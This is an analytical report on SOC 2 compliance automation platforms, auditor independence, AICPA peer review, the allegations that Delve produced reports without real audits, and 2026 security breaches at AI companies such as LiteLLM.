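Most of the evidence about whether platforms improve security comes from people with a commercial interest. Vanta advertises a customer-reported return on investment of 526% over three years. Its average user rating on AWS Marketplace is 4.6 out of 5, from more than 2,400 ratings, but many of those users wanted a report with little effort, and the rating mainly shows that they got one. The accountants who criticize the platforms compete with the cheap audit firms that some platforms work with, so readers have to judge the arguments on both sides mostly on their merits.

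The best argument for the platforms is that they get small companies to start on basic security earlier. In Sacra's *Automation Unlocks SOC 2 for Startups*, Secureframe says startups used to seek a SOC 2 report at around 100 employees and now do so at 10 to 20. A company that turns on multifactor authentication and keeps a list of leavers' accounts when it has 15 employees will have fewer forgotten logins when it has 100. This reasoning holds even if Secureframe, which benefits from the trend, has the numbers wrong.

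Platforms can also check every employee instead of a sample. Sacra's *Continuous Evidence Improves SOC 2 Assurance* argues that a six-month log of every employee's multifactor setting is stronger evidence than watching three people log in. This is right for settings a program can read, because a complete log has no sampling error, unlike a test of 25 access grants. Logs are less helpful for approvals, because the cloud provider's records show when an engineer got access but not whether the system's owner agreed beforehand. The platform can check this only if requests go through it or a connected ticketing tool.

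A platform may also find tools that nobody had listed. Companies discover about 140 of them within 90 days of connecting, according to a Vanta figure reposted by SecuritySenses. Vanta has an interest in reporting a large number, and many of those tools are probably harmless, but even one like the unlisted GPU rental account would be worth finding.

### The case against them

Companies that use the same templates end up with similar reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some providers are "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Similar controls can be appropriate, because two startups with 20 employees each, the same cloud provider and the same email service face many of the same risks and should protect their logins in the same way. The template becomes a problem when it leaves out a company's main risk. For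 example, a template written for any software company won't cover the risk that Tarnbrook faces because 15 labeling contractors can read the bucket containing its most valuable file.

A company whose dashboard shows every test passing can also come to believe that it is secure. Moss Adams warned of a "false sense of confidence", especially at companies that rely on the vendor and don't understand their own controls. The dashboard shows only what the vendor chose to check on the systems the startup connected. An engineer with spare time is also more likely to fix a failing test than to investigate a service account that no test covers, even if the failing test concerns an old laptop and the service account can copy the model.

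Tarnbrook could also use Vanta to monitor access to the weights, because Vanta lets customers send it custom data and write tests for that data. Each night, a script could query the cloud provider for every person and program that can read the bucket, including through nested permissions, and send Vanta a list with one line per identity. A custom test would then fail if any identity on the list lacked the head of infrastructure's approval. The test would have found the release software's account on the first night. But Tarnbrook would have to think of the test, write it and maintain it, and may need a more expensive plan to run it, even though it could get a clean report without doing so.

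## Who picks, pays and checks the auditor

A bank that reads a SOC 2 report on Tarnbrook, the invented contract analysis startup, relies on an auditor it didn't choose. Tarnbrook hired and paid the auditor, and may have found the auditor through its automation platform. Tarnbrook, the auditor and the platform all benefit if the report is clean and arrives on time. The bank would suffer most from a missed problem, but it has no say in how much testing the auditor does.

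Companies also pay for their own financial audits, so part of this conflict is old, but the platform's role is newer. Some vendors have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with overseas operations, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of SOC 2 reports a year. An auditor that upsets Tarnbrook may lose one client, but if it gets 300 of its 400 clients from one platform, it could lose most of its business by upsetting that platform.

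The bank can refuse a report it doesn't trust, which gives startups some reason to hire a good auditor. But the bank sees only the finished report, so this incentive works only when poor auditing is visible in it.

### Arrangements the AICPA's ethics staff flagged

In December 2022, the AICPA warned about relationships between auditors and compliance automation platforms, according to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*. One concern was a "self-review threat", which can arise when an auditor partners with a platform and bases the audit on the output of the platform's tool. The AICPA had also noticed that some platforms' websites listed auditors who didn't appear to be licensed.

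In April 2026 the AICPA's ethics staff looked at the contracts in more detail, in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) and a companion paper, AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026). They were mainly worried about self-interest, where the auditor stands to gain or lose money, and undue influence, where someone presses the auditor to give up their own judgment. The arrangements they flagged could distort an audit in these ways:

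| Arrangement | How it could distort the audit |
|---|---|
| One platform supplies most or all of the auditor's referrals | The auditor can't afford to upset the platform |
| The platform sells a package that includes the audit, and sets the audit fee | The fee may be too low for the testing the client needs |
| The platform sets the deadline | The auditor may cut testing to fit |
| The platform may observe audit work or sit in on client meetings | The platform can influence what the auditor asks and concludes |
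| The auditor agrees not to "disparage" the platform | The auditor may be unable to tell the client about problems |
| The auditor must pay the platform for access to evidence | The auditor may not get enough evidence |
| The platform guarantees a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate" | Someone has promised the conclusion before the auditor has done the work |

The staff didn't ban all of these outright. In most cases an auditor has to identify the threat, judge how serious it is and apply safeguards, then decline or end the arrangement if the safeguards aren't enough. The staff set no numerical limit on referrals, so the auditor makes the initial judgment about its own independence.

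They were firmer about fees and advertising. An auditor may charge less because it knows the platform well, but it has to set the fee itself. Its independence may be impaired if a third party effectively controls the fee. An auditor also can't avoid the rules on misleading advertising by letting a platform make the promises. Payments between an auditor and a platform may count as referral fees, which the auditor must disclose in writing to its client, in this case Tarnbrook. The bank would have to ask about them.

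The auditor must be independent of the platform as well as the client if the platform is a "responsible party" under the attestation standards. Whether it is one depends on what it does for the client and what the audit covers. The AICPA clarified its independence rules for attestation work in revisions effective June 15, 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Ethics* page. A new definition of who belongs to the audit team for these rules takes effect on December 15.

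All of these rules bind accountants, and most platforms aren't accounting firms. If a platform advertises guaranteed results, the AICPA can act only against the auditor who goes along with it.

### How peer review works

The profession's main routine check on auditors is peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. Auditors issue every SOC 2 report under AICPA standards, and AICPA members in public practice may work at a firm that issues reports under those standards only if it is enrolled in peer review (AICPA, 2025). Many states also require peer review for a license. A firm should enroll by the date of its first report. Its first review is ordinarily due 18 months later, with another every three years after that.

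A firm that performs SOC 2 examinations needs a System Review, the more thorough of the two kinds. The reviewer interviews staff, looks at training records and statements of independence, and tests a cross-section of the firm's engagements, concentrating on the riskiest. The firm then gets one of three ratings:

- **Pass:** the firm's quality system gives reasonable assurance that its work meets professional standards.
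- **Pass with deficiencies:** the system is generally sound, but the reviewer found specific weaknesses that could lead to substandard work.
- **Fail:** the system is badly designed, or the firm doesn't follow it.

The rating covers the firm's whole audit practice. If a firm mostly audits pension plans and has a few SOC 2 clients, its pass may depend very little on its SOC 2 work. The firm also chooses its own reviewer, just as a company chooses its own auditor, which creates a similar conflict of interest. As a safeguard, a committee at a state accounting society or similar body has to accept the review.

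A new firm that signs 20 reports a month could issue 360 before its first peer review is due. Some delay is unavoidable because a reviewer needs finished work to inspect, but customers may take enrollment in peer review as a sign of quality. Pearlman, a researcher at the risk management company Lema, writes in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, "Enrolled does not mean reviewed." Pearlman adds that the same people can move from one firm to another, which could let them use the gap to avoid review.

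### What the official figures show

Peer reviewers call an engagement "nonconforming" if the auditor didn't perform it or report on it in line with professional standards in all material respects. AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) gives these results for SOC reports of all types:

| Year the review was accepted | SOC reports inspected | Nonconforming | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 214 | 15 | 7% |
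| 2023 | 236 | 37 | 16% |
| 2024 | 216 | 41 | 19% |
| All three years | 666 | 93 | 14% |

Each firm is reviewed only once every three years, so the 2022 and 2024 figures mostly cover different firms, and the rise between them is less alarming than it looks. The three-year total is a safer guide. At 14%, it is slightly worse than the 12% or so for engagements of every type. Reviewers concentrate on risky engagements, so 14% isn't an estimate for all SOC reports. Virginia's state accounting society, VSCPA, lists 21 SOC reports inspected and none nonconforming, though these may come from only a few firms.

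The true share could also be higher, because peer reviewers miss some problems. The AICPA has experts recheck a random sample of engagements in high-risk categories. From 2022 to 2024, they found 75 nonconforming engagements, of which the original reviewers had caught 48, or 64%. Most of the rechecked work was on employee benefit plans and government grants, so reviewers of SOC reports may do better or worse. A newer edition, the AICPA's *2025 Annual Report on Oversight* (2026), came out in May.

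### Secureframe's search of the public records

The AICPA doesn't publish a breakdown of ratings for SOC 2 firms, but Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, tried to construct one. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which recommends auditors to customers of its automation platform. The company downloaded all 24,041 firm records in the AICPA's public file. To find the SOC 2 auditors among them, it used 12 public directories and industry sources, and searched 19,083 peer review documents for mentions of SOC work. It ended up with 261 firms:

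| Public record in March 2026 | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 193 | 73.9% |
| Reviewed, but rating hidden | 31 | 11.9% |
| Last review accepted more than three years ago | 17 | 6.5% |
| Enrolled but never reviewed | 9 | 3.4% |
| Pass with deficiencies | 7 | 2.7% |
| Fail | 4 | 1.5% |

Of the 204 firms with a recent public rating, 95% had a clean pass, compared with 85% of all firms in the file that published a rating. These ratings measure something different from the official figures, which seem worse. A firm can pass even if a reviewer finds a bad engagement, and firms with good ratings have more reason to publish them.

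The method probably also favors respectable firms, because it could find a firm only through a directory or a published document and couldn't count auditors who never enrolled. However, the four failures may have been for work unrelated to SOC 2, and some of the 17 older reviews were still within the normal deadline, although one was more than 13 years old.

Ratings are confidential by default, so a hidden rating isn't evidence of a bad one. Firms have to publish their ratings if they audit under government standards or join certain AICPA quality centers, and other firms can choose to. More than half the firms in the file keep theirs private. Rubbinaccio sensibly suggests asking a firm for its rating directly, although Secureframe benefits if buyers decide that finding an auditor on their own is risky.

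### Why one file is no longer enough

Suppose an auditor reuses one file for every client and changes only the name. A peer reviewer who opens Tarnbrook's file might find reasonable controls, a sample of 25 access grants and a tidy conclusion. The reviewer would have to open another client's file to discover that a company with six employees and no contractors had the same risk assessment.

In a May 2026 alert, the AICPA warned peer reviewers that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often insufficient, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Reviewers should ask how the audit firm uses compliance automation platforms, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the answers suggest a higher risk, reviewers may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners. They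 then compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

If an audit firm hasn't designed its work around each client's risks, its engagements are nonconforming. The firm is then more likely to receive a deficiency in its rating, and it may have to change its quality system or have an outsider review its finished work.

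AICPA staff planned to start identifying upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms on June 1, and to give the lead reviewers early guidance and help selecting engagements. This should make template audits much easier to detect, but only when a firm's review comes around. A firm whose last review covered the year to December 2025 ordinarily wouldn't need another until June 2029. According to Maner Costerisan's *Peer Review Newsletter*, the AICPA also introduced a short annual questionnaire in June on the kinds of work firms are taking on. This could help it notice a firm that moves into SOC 2 between reviews.

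### Discipline

A bad peer review usually leads to remedial work. Training was the most common follow-up in 2024, accounting for 1,813 of the 3,325 actions that committees required across all types of engagement. State boards of accountancy license firms and can revoke their licenses, but public cases about SOC 2 work are hard to find.

The compliance vendor Probo complained in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) that people had repeatedly reported firms for meaningless audits and that none had faced meaningful discipline. The audit firm Linford & Co wrote to state regulators about "audit mills" and asked them to revoke the licenses of auditors who ignore the independence rules. Its letter appears in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026).

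The same papers include a draft annual report from New York's peer review committee, which referred 31 matters to the state's disciplinary office in 2025 for serious noncompliance with the peer review program. The committee doesn't mention SOC 2. New York treats failure to cooperate with peer review as unprofessional conduct, so it can discipline a firm without proving that a particular audit was bad.

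The 2026 allegations against the compliance startup Delve increased scrutiny of auditors. In a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance company, which it doesn't name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards, weren't enrolled in peer review or lacked a license, and says it can refer cases to state boards.

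### Standards under revision

Since December 15, 2025, accounting firms of every size that perform SOC examinations have had to follow a new, stricter standard for managing the quality of their work, as Linford & Co explains.

Changes to the audits themselves will take longer. In February and March 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board issued drafts covering attestation work in general, including SOC 2 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026). According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), auditors would face more detailed requirements on whether evidence is relevant and reliable, and would have to consider possible fraud when assessing risks. An auditor would find it harder to defend accepting a platform's dashboard without checking the data behind it. The board received 23 responses and began discussing them in August.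 The proposed start date is June 15, 2029.

The SOC 2 criteria may change sooner. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA proposed a reorganized set in October 2026, with new points of focus on AI. Their topics include AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. Umesh doesn't list theft of model weights among them. Comments are open until January 15, 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the AICPA also proposed new criteria for system descriptions in November.

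The AICPA is also exploring a SOC Quality Center, and membership could serve as a badge for audit firms. If it worked like the existing centers Rubbinaccio describes, members would have to publish their peer review ratings. Weak firms could choose not to join, but customers might then ask why an auditor wasn't a member.

### The commercial interests on both sides

Platforms answer their critics by saying they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. A startup with 12 employees may be unable to afford a large firm's audit, and without a cheaper option it might have no independent check. Even KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) credits the platforms with "significant efficiency and accessibility". This argument is good for cheap software but weaker for cheap audits, because an auditor still needs time to test the controls.

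The critics also have a commercial interest. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* warns about newcomers who offer reports "at high discounts" and often lack the perspective of an established firm like KPMG. Linford & Co's letter to regulators came with an article that ends by inviting prospective clients to talk. The four accountants quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's article on "fast and easy" reports all work for firms in this market and sit on the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, which is collecting comments on the new criteria. The group's chair, Sean Linton, spoke of "intense fee pressures" on mid-sized firms.

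Cohn (2026), in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*, reports that Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member who now works at Oath Verified, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology companies. Others, not only competitors, worry about cheap audits. Kelly (2026), a journalist who runs an independent blog on compliance, told company boards in *Boardroom* to question the reliability of "SOC audit mills".

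The complaint about identical reports is the most convincing, because anyone with several reports from one firm can check it. The claim that a low price is itself a sign of bad work has less support. A small firm may have low overheads, and the AICPA's figures don't compare cheap auditors with expensive ones. Established firms also depend on their clients for next year's fee, so refusing referrals from platforms removes only one of the conflicts of interest.

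### Checking an audit firm

Tarnbrook should make these checks before it hires an auditor, and the bank can make most of them once it has the firm's name from the opinion:

1. Look up the license with the state board or in CPAverify, a database from the national association of state boards. Federal regulators use it too, according to NASBA's *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*. AICPA membership is no substitute, because it is voluntary, as SOC 2 Auditors' *How Do You Verify Your SOC 2 Auditor's AICPA Membership?* points out. The firm may also need its own permit in states such as California, according to SOC 2 Auditors.
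2. Search for disciplinary orders. Some boards, such as the Minnesota Board of Accountancy, post them online.
3. Find the firm in the AICPA's public peer review file. Read the report if there is one, check its date and whether the reviewer looked at SOC work, and ask for the rating if it is hidden. A missing firm may not be enrolled, but ask before drawing conclusions, since New York's committee found that some peer review data was late or inaccurate.
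4. Ask how the startup found the auditor, who set the fee, and whether any money passed between the auditor and the platform. It also helps to know what share of the auditor's clients come from that platform.
5. Ask how many SOC 2 reports the firm signs each year and how many people do the work. Four examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year have 7,200 hours between them. If they produce 1,000 reports, each one gets about seven hours.

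A large bank can also use the peer reviewers' method, since it probably has SOC 2 reports from dozens of vendors on file. It can compare reports signed by the same firm. Similar password controls are nothing to worry about. But if an AI startup and a payroll processor have the same list of risks, or a company with no contractors has a control for removing contractors' access, the bank should ask the auditor why.

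## The allegations that Delve produced reports without real audits

In early 2026 an anonymous author made much the same comparison on almost 500 SOC 2 files from one automation platform, Delve. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote auditors' test results and conclusions itself, and that accounting firms signed them without a real audit. Delve denies the allegations. Two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023, and it raised $32 million in July 2025, promising to get startups through compliance in days. Its customers included AI startups such as Bland and Lovable, whose product writes software from a user's description.

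DeepDelver claims to work for a former Delve client. Anyone can check some of the evidence, but other parts depend on trusting an author who hasn't given a name or an employer.

### Where the files came from

In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve clients to say that a spreadsheet with links to their draft reports was open to the public. Inc. reported that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the leak a few days later and assured clients that their reports were still valid. In his email, which DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik blamed "human error".

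By April the explanation had changed. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik describes a cyberattack by someone who bought Delve's product under false pretenses and copied internal data, including the spreadsheet. Both accounts could be true, since an attacker can download a file that an employee left open. In both, the spreadsheet is Delve's own, so readers don't have to rely on DeepDelver's word for its origin. Someone could still have altered individual files before posting them, but Kaushik's post doesn't identify an altered report.

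### Identical results in 259 files

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 files and 81 forms for ISO 27001. DeepDelver searched the SOC 2 files for stock phrases and found a sentence about installing "an Endpoint Security Solution" (software that protects laptops and similar devices) in 493 of them. The exception was the report on Duos Edge, which is part of a listed company and had written its own description.

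Some of the 494 files are duplicates, and others are tests with company names like "g" and "sdf", so the files represent fewer than 494 companies. The spreadsheet was called "Ongoing Accorp audits", after the accounting firm named in most of the drafts, so the 99.8% match describes Delve's work with that firm better than its work with all its customers.

A shared sentence in the system description is weak evidence of anything improper. Platforms supply templates for this part of a report, and auditors often draft it too. But an auditor is supposed to write the test results after looking at a particular company's evidence, and those were identical as well. In all 259 Type II files, the same four controls had a note that nobody could test whether they worked:

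- **Responding to security incidents**, because there had been none.
- **Telling staff about significant changes in key roles**, because there had been none.
- **Deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves**, because no customer had left.
- **Maintaining cybersecurity insurance**, because there had been no cyber incidents.

Any one of these notes could be true of a small company with a short observation period, but they are very unlikely to be true of every company. Suppose the 259 files represent only 200 real companies, and each had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period. The chance that all 200 did so would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

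The insurance note doesn't make sense, because an auditor can test that control by reading the insurance policy, whether or not anyone has attacked the company. Someone apparently copied the reason from the control on incidents into a master template, and the software then reproduced it 259 times.

The test entries show how this could happen. For the company called "g", the software generated a document that included an "Independent Service Auditor's Report", although no auditor can have examined g. If the files are genuine, Delve's system could write the auditor's part of a report without an audit, and hundreds of drafts contained the same results.

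### Whether the auditors changed anything before signing

All of these files were drafts. An auditor could in principle have received a draft with "no exceptions noted" already filled in, tested the controls properly, and corrected the results where necessary. That would be bad practice, but it would still have been a real audit.

DeepDelver found draft reports for real clients that already contained the auditor's tests, results and final conclusion, even though the clients hadn't yet supplied their signature, company description or network diagram. The auditor may have looked at the clients' evidence on the platform by then, so the drafts don't prove that nobody tested the controls. But the auditor's opinion also covers the system description, which the auditor couldn't have judged before the client provided it.

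DeepDelver also compared drafts with final reports. The post shows both versions side by side for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, and the only difference DeepDelver found was Accorp's digital signature. DeepDelver writes that the same was true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but doesn't show those comparisons. A customer with a final report could repeat the comparison in a few minutes.

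An auditor who tested everything and found no problems would also leave the draft unchanged. In *Inside Delve's Trusted Compliance Process*, published before DeepDelver's post, Delve says its clients rarely see exceptions because its staff check the evidence before the audit. This could help a client fix a missing policy, but if a former employee's key stayed active for 19 days in February, nothing done in June can undo the late removal. Exceptions are common in SOC 2 reports, so it would be surprising if hundreds of startups had no late removals or missed approvals between them.

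Another error suggests that nobody read the reports closely. According to DeepDelver, management's assertion in every Type II report from Accorp refers to all five categories of criteria, including confidentiality and privacy, but the controls and tests cover only security. A bank that read the assertion might think an auditor had examined how the startup protects confidential information.

Together, this evidence strongly suggests that at least some auditors signed what Delve gave them. The firms' working papers, which record what the auditors tested and found, could settle the matter. A peer reviewer can ask to see them, but the public can't.

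### What the trust pages claimed about access

DeepDelver's analysis of trust pages relies on public pages rather than the leak. The author collected every page they could find that Delve hosted for a client whose only framework was SOC 2, and extracted the list of controls from the data embedded in each one. Of 322 pages, 321 listed the same 51 controls. The other page had some extra items from GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

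According to DeepDelver, a client could publish its page before doing any work, and the page would show every control as complete. The controls included "Access reviews conducted" and "Access revoked upon termination". DeepDelver names access reviews among the controls that Delve's platform didn't support at all, but the post also includes a list of the platform's forms, which gives a more mixed picture:

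| Step | Control on the trust pages | Forms on DeepDelver's list |
|---|---|---|
| Granting access | "Access control procedures established" | Access Request Form |
| Removing a leaver's access | "Access revoked upon termination" | Access Termination Form, Employee Offboarding Checklist |
| Reviewing access | "Access reviews conducted" | None |

Delve also had a form for employees who change position. So a startup could use Delve to record who asked for access and when someone removed it. The forms show only what someone typed, though, and it's unclear whether that was true. DeepDelver writes that almost every form came with default answers, but the examples in the post are for board meetings and simulated security incidents, not access.

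The list supports DeepDelver's claim about access reviews, though the author acknowledges that there may have been other forms they couldn't see. Some of the 321 companies probably reviewed access in a spreadsheet without using Delve. But "Access reviews conducted" appeared on the page whether or not a company had reviewed access, so customers couldn't tell from it whether a review had happened.

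The template for the system description stated that remote access went through a bastion host (a guarded server that people must pass through to reach the others) and a virtual private network. At an AI startup, this would describe how engineers reach the servers that run the model. DeepDelver writes that Delve never asked for evidence of a bastion host, and neither did the auditors. The surrounding text was the same whichever cloud provider the client used.

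Delve describes its process quite differently. In the article on its "trusted" process, it says that its software checks access logs for correct permissions and that an employee reviews access request logs before each audit. These checks would be useful, but the article gives no example of a log or of a problem that either check found. Readers have only Delve's word that the checks happen, just as they have only DeepDelver's word that nobody asked about the bastion host.

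### What rests on one client's word

The most damaging stories in the post come from DeepDelver's own company. DeepDelver writes that the compliance work there took about four hours plus two hours per employee, and that doing it properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. Delve allegedly marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for some employees who had missed their onboarding tasks. The company's report also said the auditor had selected "a sample of new contractors" and found no exceptions, although the company had no contractors. QuesTek's auditor wrote "No testing performed" in the same situation.

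The company's payroll and report could prove or disprove the contractor story, but outsiders can't check them because the company is anonymous. DeepDelver says people at other clients saw the same patterns, but they are anonymous too.

The author also admits to adopting policies they knew were inaccurate, and to staying silent when Delve's software gave a prospective customer false answers based on those policies. People don't usually invent admissions like that, which makes the account more believable. But because the author was involved, they also have a reason to put as much of the blame as possible on Delve.

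The post doesn't provide enough evidence for two other allegations. One is that Delve's leaders knew the reports were fraudulent. The spreadsheet suggests that senior people helped test the software that generated the drafts, but it doesn't show what they believed the auditors would do with those drafts. The other is that several audit firms were Indian operations with little more than a mailing address in the United States. Working from India doesn't make an audit bad, but a SOC 2 report does need a licensed CPA firm. The drafts included a license number for Accorp that a reader could check with the state board.

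A second post, on March 28, drew on screenshots and videos from a Delve employee, according to the consultancy DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* also mentions Slack messages. If the material is genuine, the allegations no longer depend on clients alone. Delve's founders responded in a video on April 3 that the source was "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", as MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported.

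### Delve's defense

In its first reply, *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that independent, licensed auditors issue the audit reports, not Delve, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It said reports look alike because compliance standards lead companies to similar controls. It described the pre-written documents as templates for customers to edit and denied that they amount to fake evidence. Delve also said its product has more than 120 automated integrations and "subservices", while DeepDelver counted 14 real integrations.

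Delve didn't sign the reports, and DeepDelver doesn't claim that it did. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve has compared itself to tax preparation software, which fills in the taxpayer's own return. But the leaked drafts also contained the auditor's findings, which are more like a tax inspector's conclusions than part of a taxpayer's return.

Delve's description of its process doesn't help its defense. Delve says that the customer gets a draft report to edit, and that the auditors test the controls "next." If the leaked files are those drafts, they contained the results of tests that nobody had done yet.

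The point about independent auditors is weakened by the fact that an auditor can be licensed and have no formal tie to Delve but still rely on it for most of its clients. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months used either Accorp or one other firm, but doesn't explain the calculation. Delve's marketing page offered to handle everything from "sourcing your auditor" to delivering an "exception-free" report, and said the price included the audit. An auditor that found an exception would therefore break a promise Delve had made to the client. The AICPA's ethics staff have warned about packaged audits and promises of clean results.

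Delve is largely right about templates, because similar startups can reasonably share controls and even wording. Shared templates explain the 493 matching descriptions fairly well, and some of the similarity between the trust pages, but not why 259 files had the same test results. Neither the first reply nor Kaushik's April post addresses the matching results. Delve had earlier told customers that "no two audit reports are the same", and its examples of tailoring were the organization chart and network diagram, two of the four items that DeepDelver says clients supplied themselves.

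Delve also says the templates came from the auditors, but one pair of drafts casts some doubt on this. On the same day in September 2025, the software produced two drafts for a company called Coretsu, first with Accorp on the cover and then with a different firm, Accorian. The second draft still had Accorp's license number at the end of the auditor's conclusion. It looks as though Delve had one text and changed the cover, though someone may have started from the wrong firm's template.

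The files partly support Delve on the question of fake evidence. DeepDelver published the default text for a board meeting, which is mostly a list of topics such as budgets and hiring, with blanks for action items and the next date. A company could use it honestly as an agenda. But Delve put the text in a field labeled "Meeting minutes", so a client could create a record of a meeting that never took place by adding a date and clicking "save". The client would be responsible for the false record, but Delve would still be responsible for making it so easy to create. The default text has no bearing on the allegation that Delve itself marked employees' checks as complete.

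The dispute over integrations matters for access controls because a platform can't check whether former employees still have accounts on systems it isn't connected to. DeepDelver counted the integrations that required a login to the outside service and concluded that the others only stored forms and screenshots. Delve's figure of 120 includes "subservices", so the two counts measure different things. Kaushik later said that the product had more than 600 automated tests. Delve's replies don't list them, so readers can't tell how many concern access.

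### A real audit with a borrowed description

DeepDelver got Lovable's report by asking Lovable for a copy. The auditor was another firm, Prescient Assurance, and DeepDelver read its opinion, tests and conclusions as specific to Lovable. In this case, the report supports Delve's claim that independent auditors examined its customers. DeepDelver's statement that Delve generated identical reports for all its clients, including Lovable, is therefore too broad.

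The same report counts against Delve's claim that it tailored the process to each company. Lovable's system description had the standard text, including the usual grammatical mistakes, and stated that the company used a bastion host and virtual private networks. Prescient had tested neither. The lack of testing doesn't prove that Lovable's claims were false, although DeepDelver concludes that they were.

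For a customer who wants to know who can access Lovable's systems, this may be more worrying than the Accorp drafts. The auditor was reputable and the tests were real, so buyers' usual checks on an audit firm would have found nothing wrong. The customer would have had to compare each access statement in the description with the list of tests and notice that some had no matching test.

### What happened after the posts

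In the days after the first post, Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 clients it named. Only a handful replied, none defended Delve, and many had already publicly announced a move to another platform. *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Lovable said it had left Delve in late 2025, had redone one security certification and was redoing others. The article also reports a new allegation from DeepDelver that Delve was refusing refunds.

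On April 4, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it in 2024. Infinity Compliance reports that Y Combinator removed Delve's profile from its directory. The AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance company it hasn't named.

Delve also changed how it works. Kaushik apologized to customers in April and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, though it had previously described its network as vetted. It was also "halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows" and making clear on the platform that its templates were only starting points. Kaushik didn't admit that any report was false, but these changes closely match DeepDelver's main complaints, and the halt implies that Delve had automation that interacted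 with audit workflows.

Delve offered all active customers a free penetration test and a free second audit. It promised that the new auditors would be "AICPA-accredited", which isn't a real qualification, since state boards license accounting firms. Kaushik wrote that a "significant number" of customers had accepted, but gave no figure.

A second audit can correct a good deal, but it can't replace access reviews that never took place. A new auditor can see who has access to a startup's systems today and use old cloud logs to work out when former employees lost access. If nobody reviewed access last spring, the startup would have to start holding reviews and complete a new observation period before any auditor could honestly report that they had taken place.

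## AI company breaches and whether SOC 2 reports predict security

A breach at a company with a SOC 2 report has three obvious explanations. The company may have lacked a control it reported having, the control may have worked but been no use against that attack, or the attackers may have come in through a system the report didn't cover. Three incidents in 2026 involved AI companies: malware in LiteLLM's software, a compromise of Context AI that led to a breach at the hosting company Vercel, and a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers.

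### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM makes open-source software that gives developers one interface to more than 100 AI models. On March 25, its website advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications it had obtained through Delve, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). TechInformed, a trade publication, found that LiteLLM offered enterprise customers Type I and Type II reports. Neither outlet names the auditor or the audit period.

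The day before, attackers had uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Trivy's maintainer said an attacker had published malicious releases of the scanner on March 19.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three causes. First, LiteLLM hadn't specified which version of the Trivy scanner to use, so its build system, which tests and packages each release, could pick up a malicious one. Second, every step of the build shared one environment. Third, that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them.

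A working control under CC6.3 (least privilege) would have let only the publishing step read those credentials. CC6.8 (malicious software) covers the scanner itself, and TechInformed also cites CC9.2 (vendors). Auditors using ordinary tests could easily have missed these credentials, as they missed Tarnbrook's service account. LiteLLM did scan its code for weaknesses, so it would have passed an audit check for scanning.

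The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is more plausible because, at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads, even if every user had taken the newest version.

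The blogger paddo's *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK later put the damage at more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count, so it probably covers more than direct downloads.

The evidence suggests that a control was missing, but doesn't show whether LiteLLM had reported having it. Someone with the old report could check whether it described limits on release credentials. The report's scope is another possible explanation. If it covered only LiteLLM's hosted cloud service, which wasn't affected, it might have left out the pipeline that published the open-source package.

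### LiteLLM in October

LiteLLM then replaced Delve with Vanta and promised to find independent auditors. By early September it had a new Type II report, which LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* describes as "validated by an independent auditor". The announcement doesn't name the auditor or the audit period. On October 21, attackers published another malicious release.

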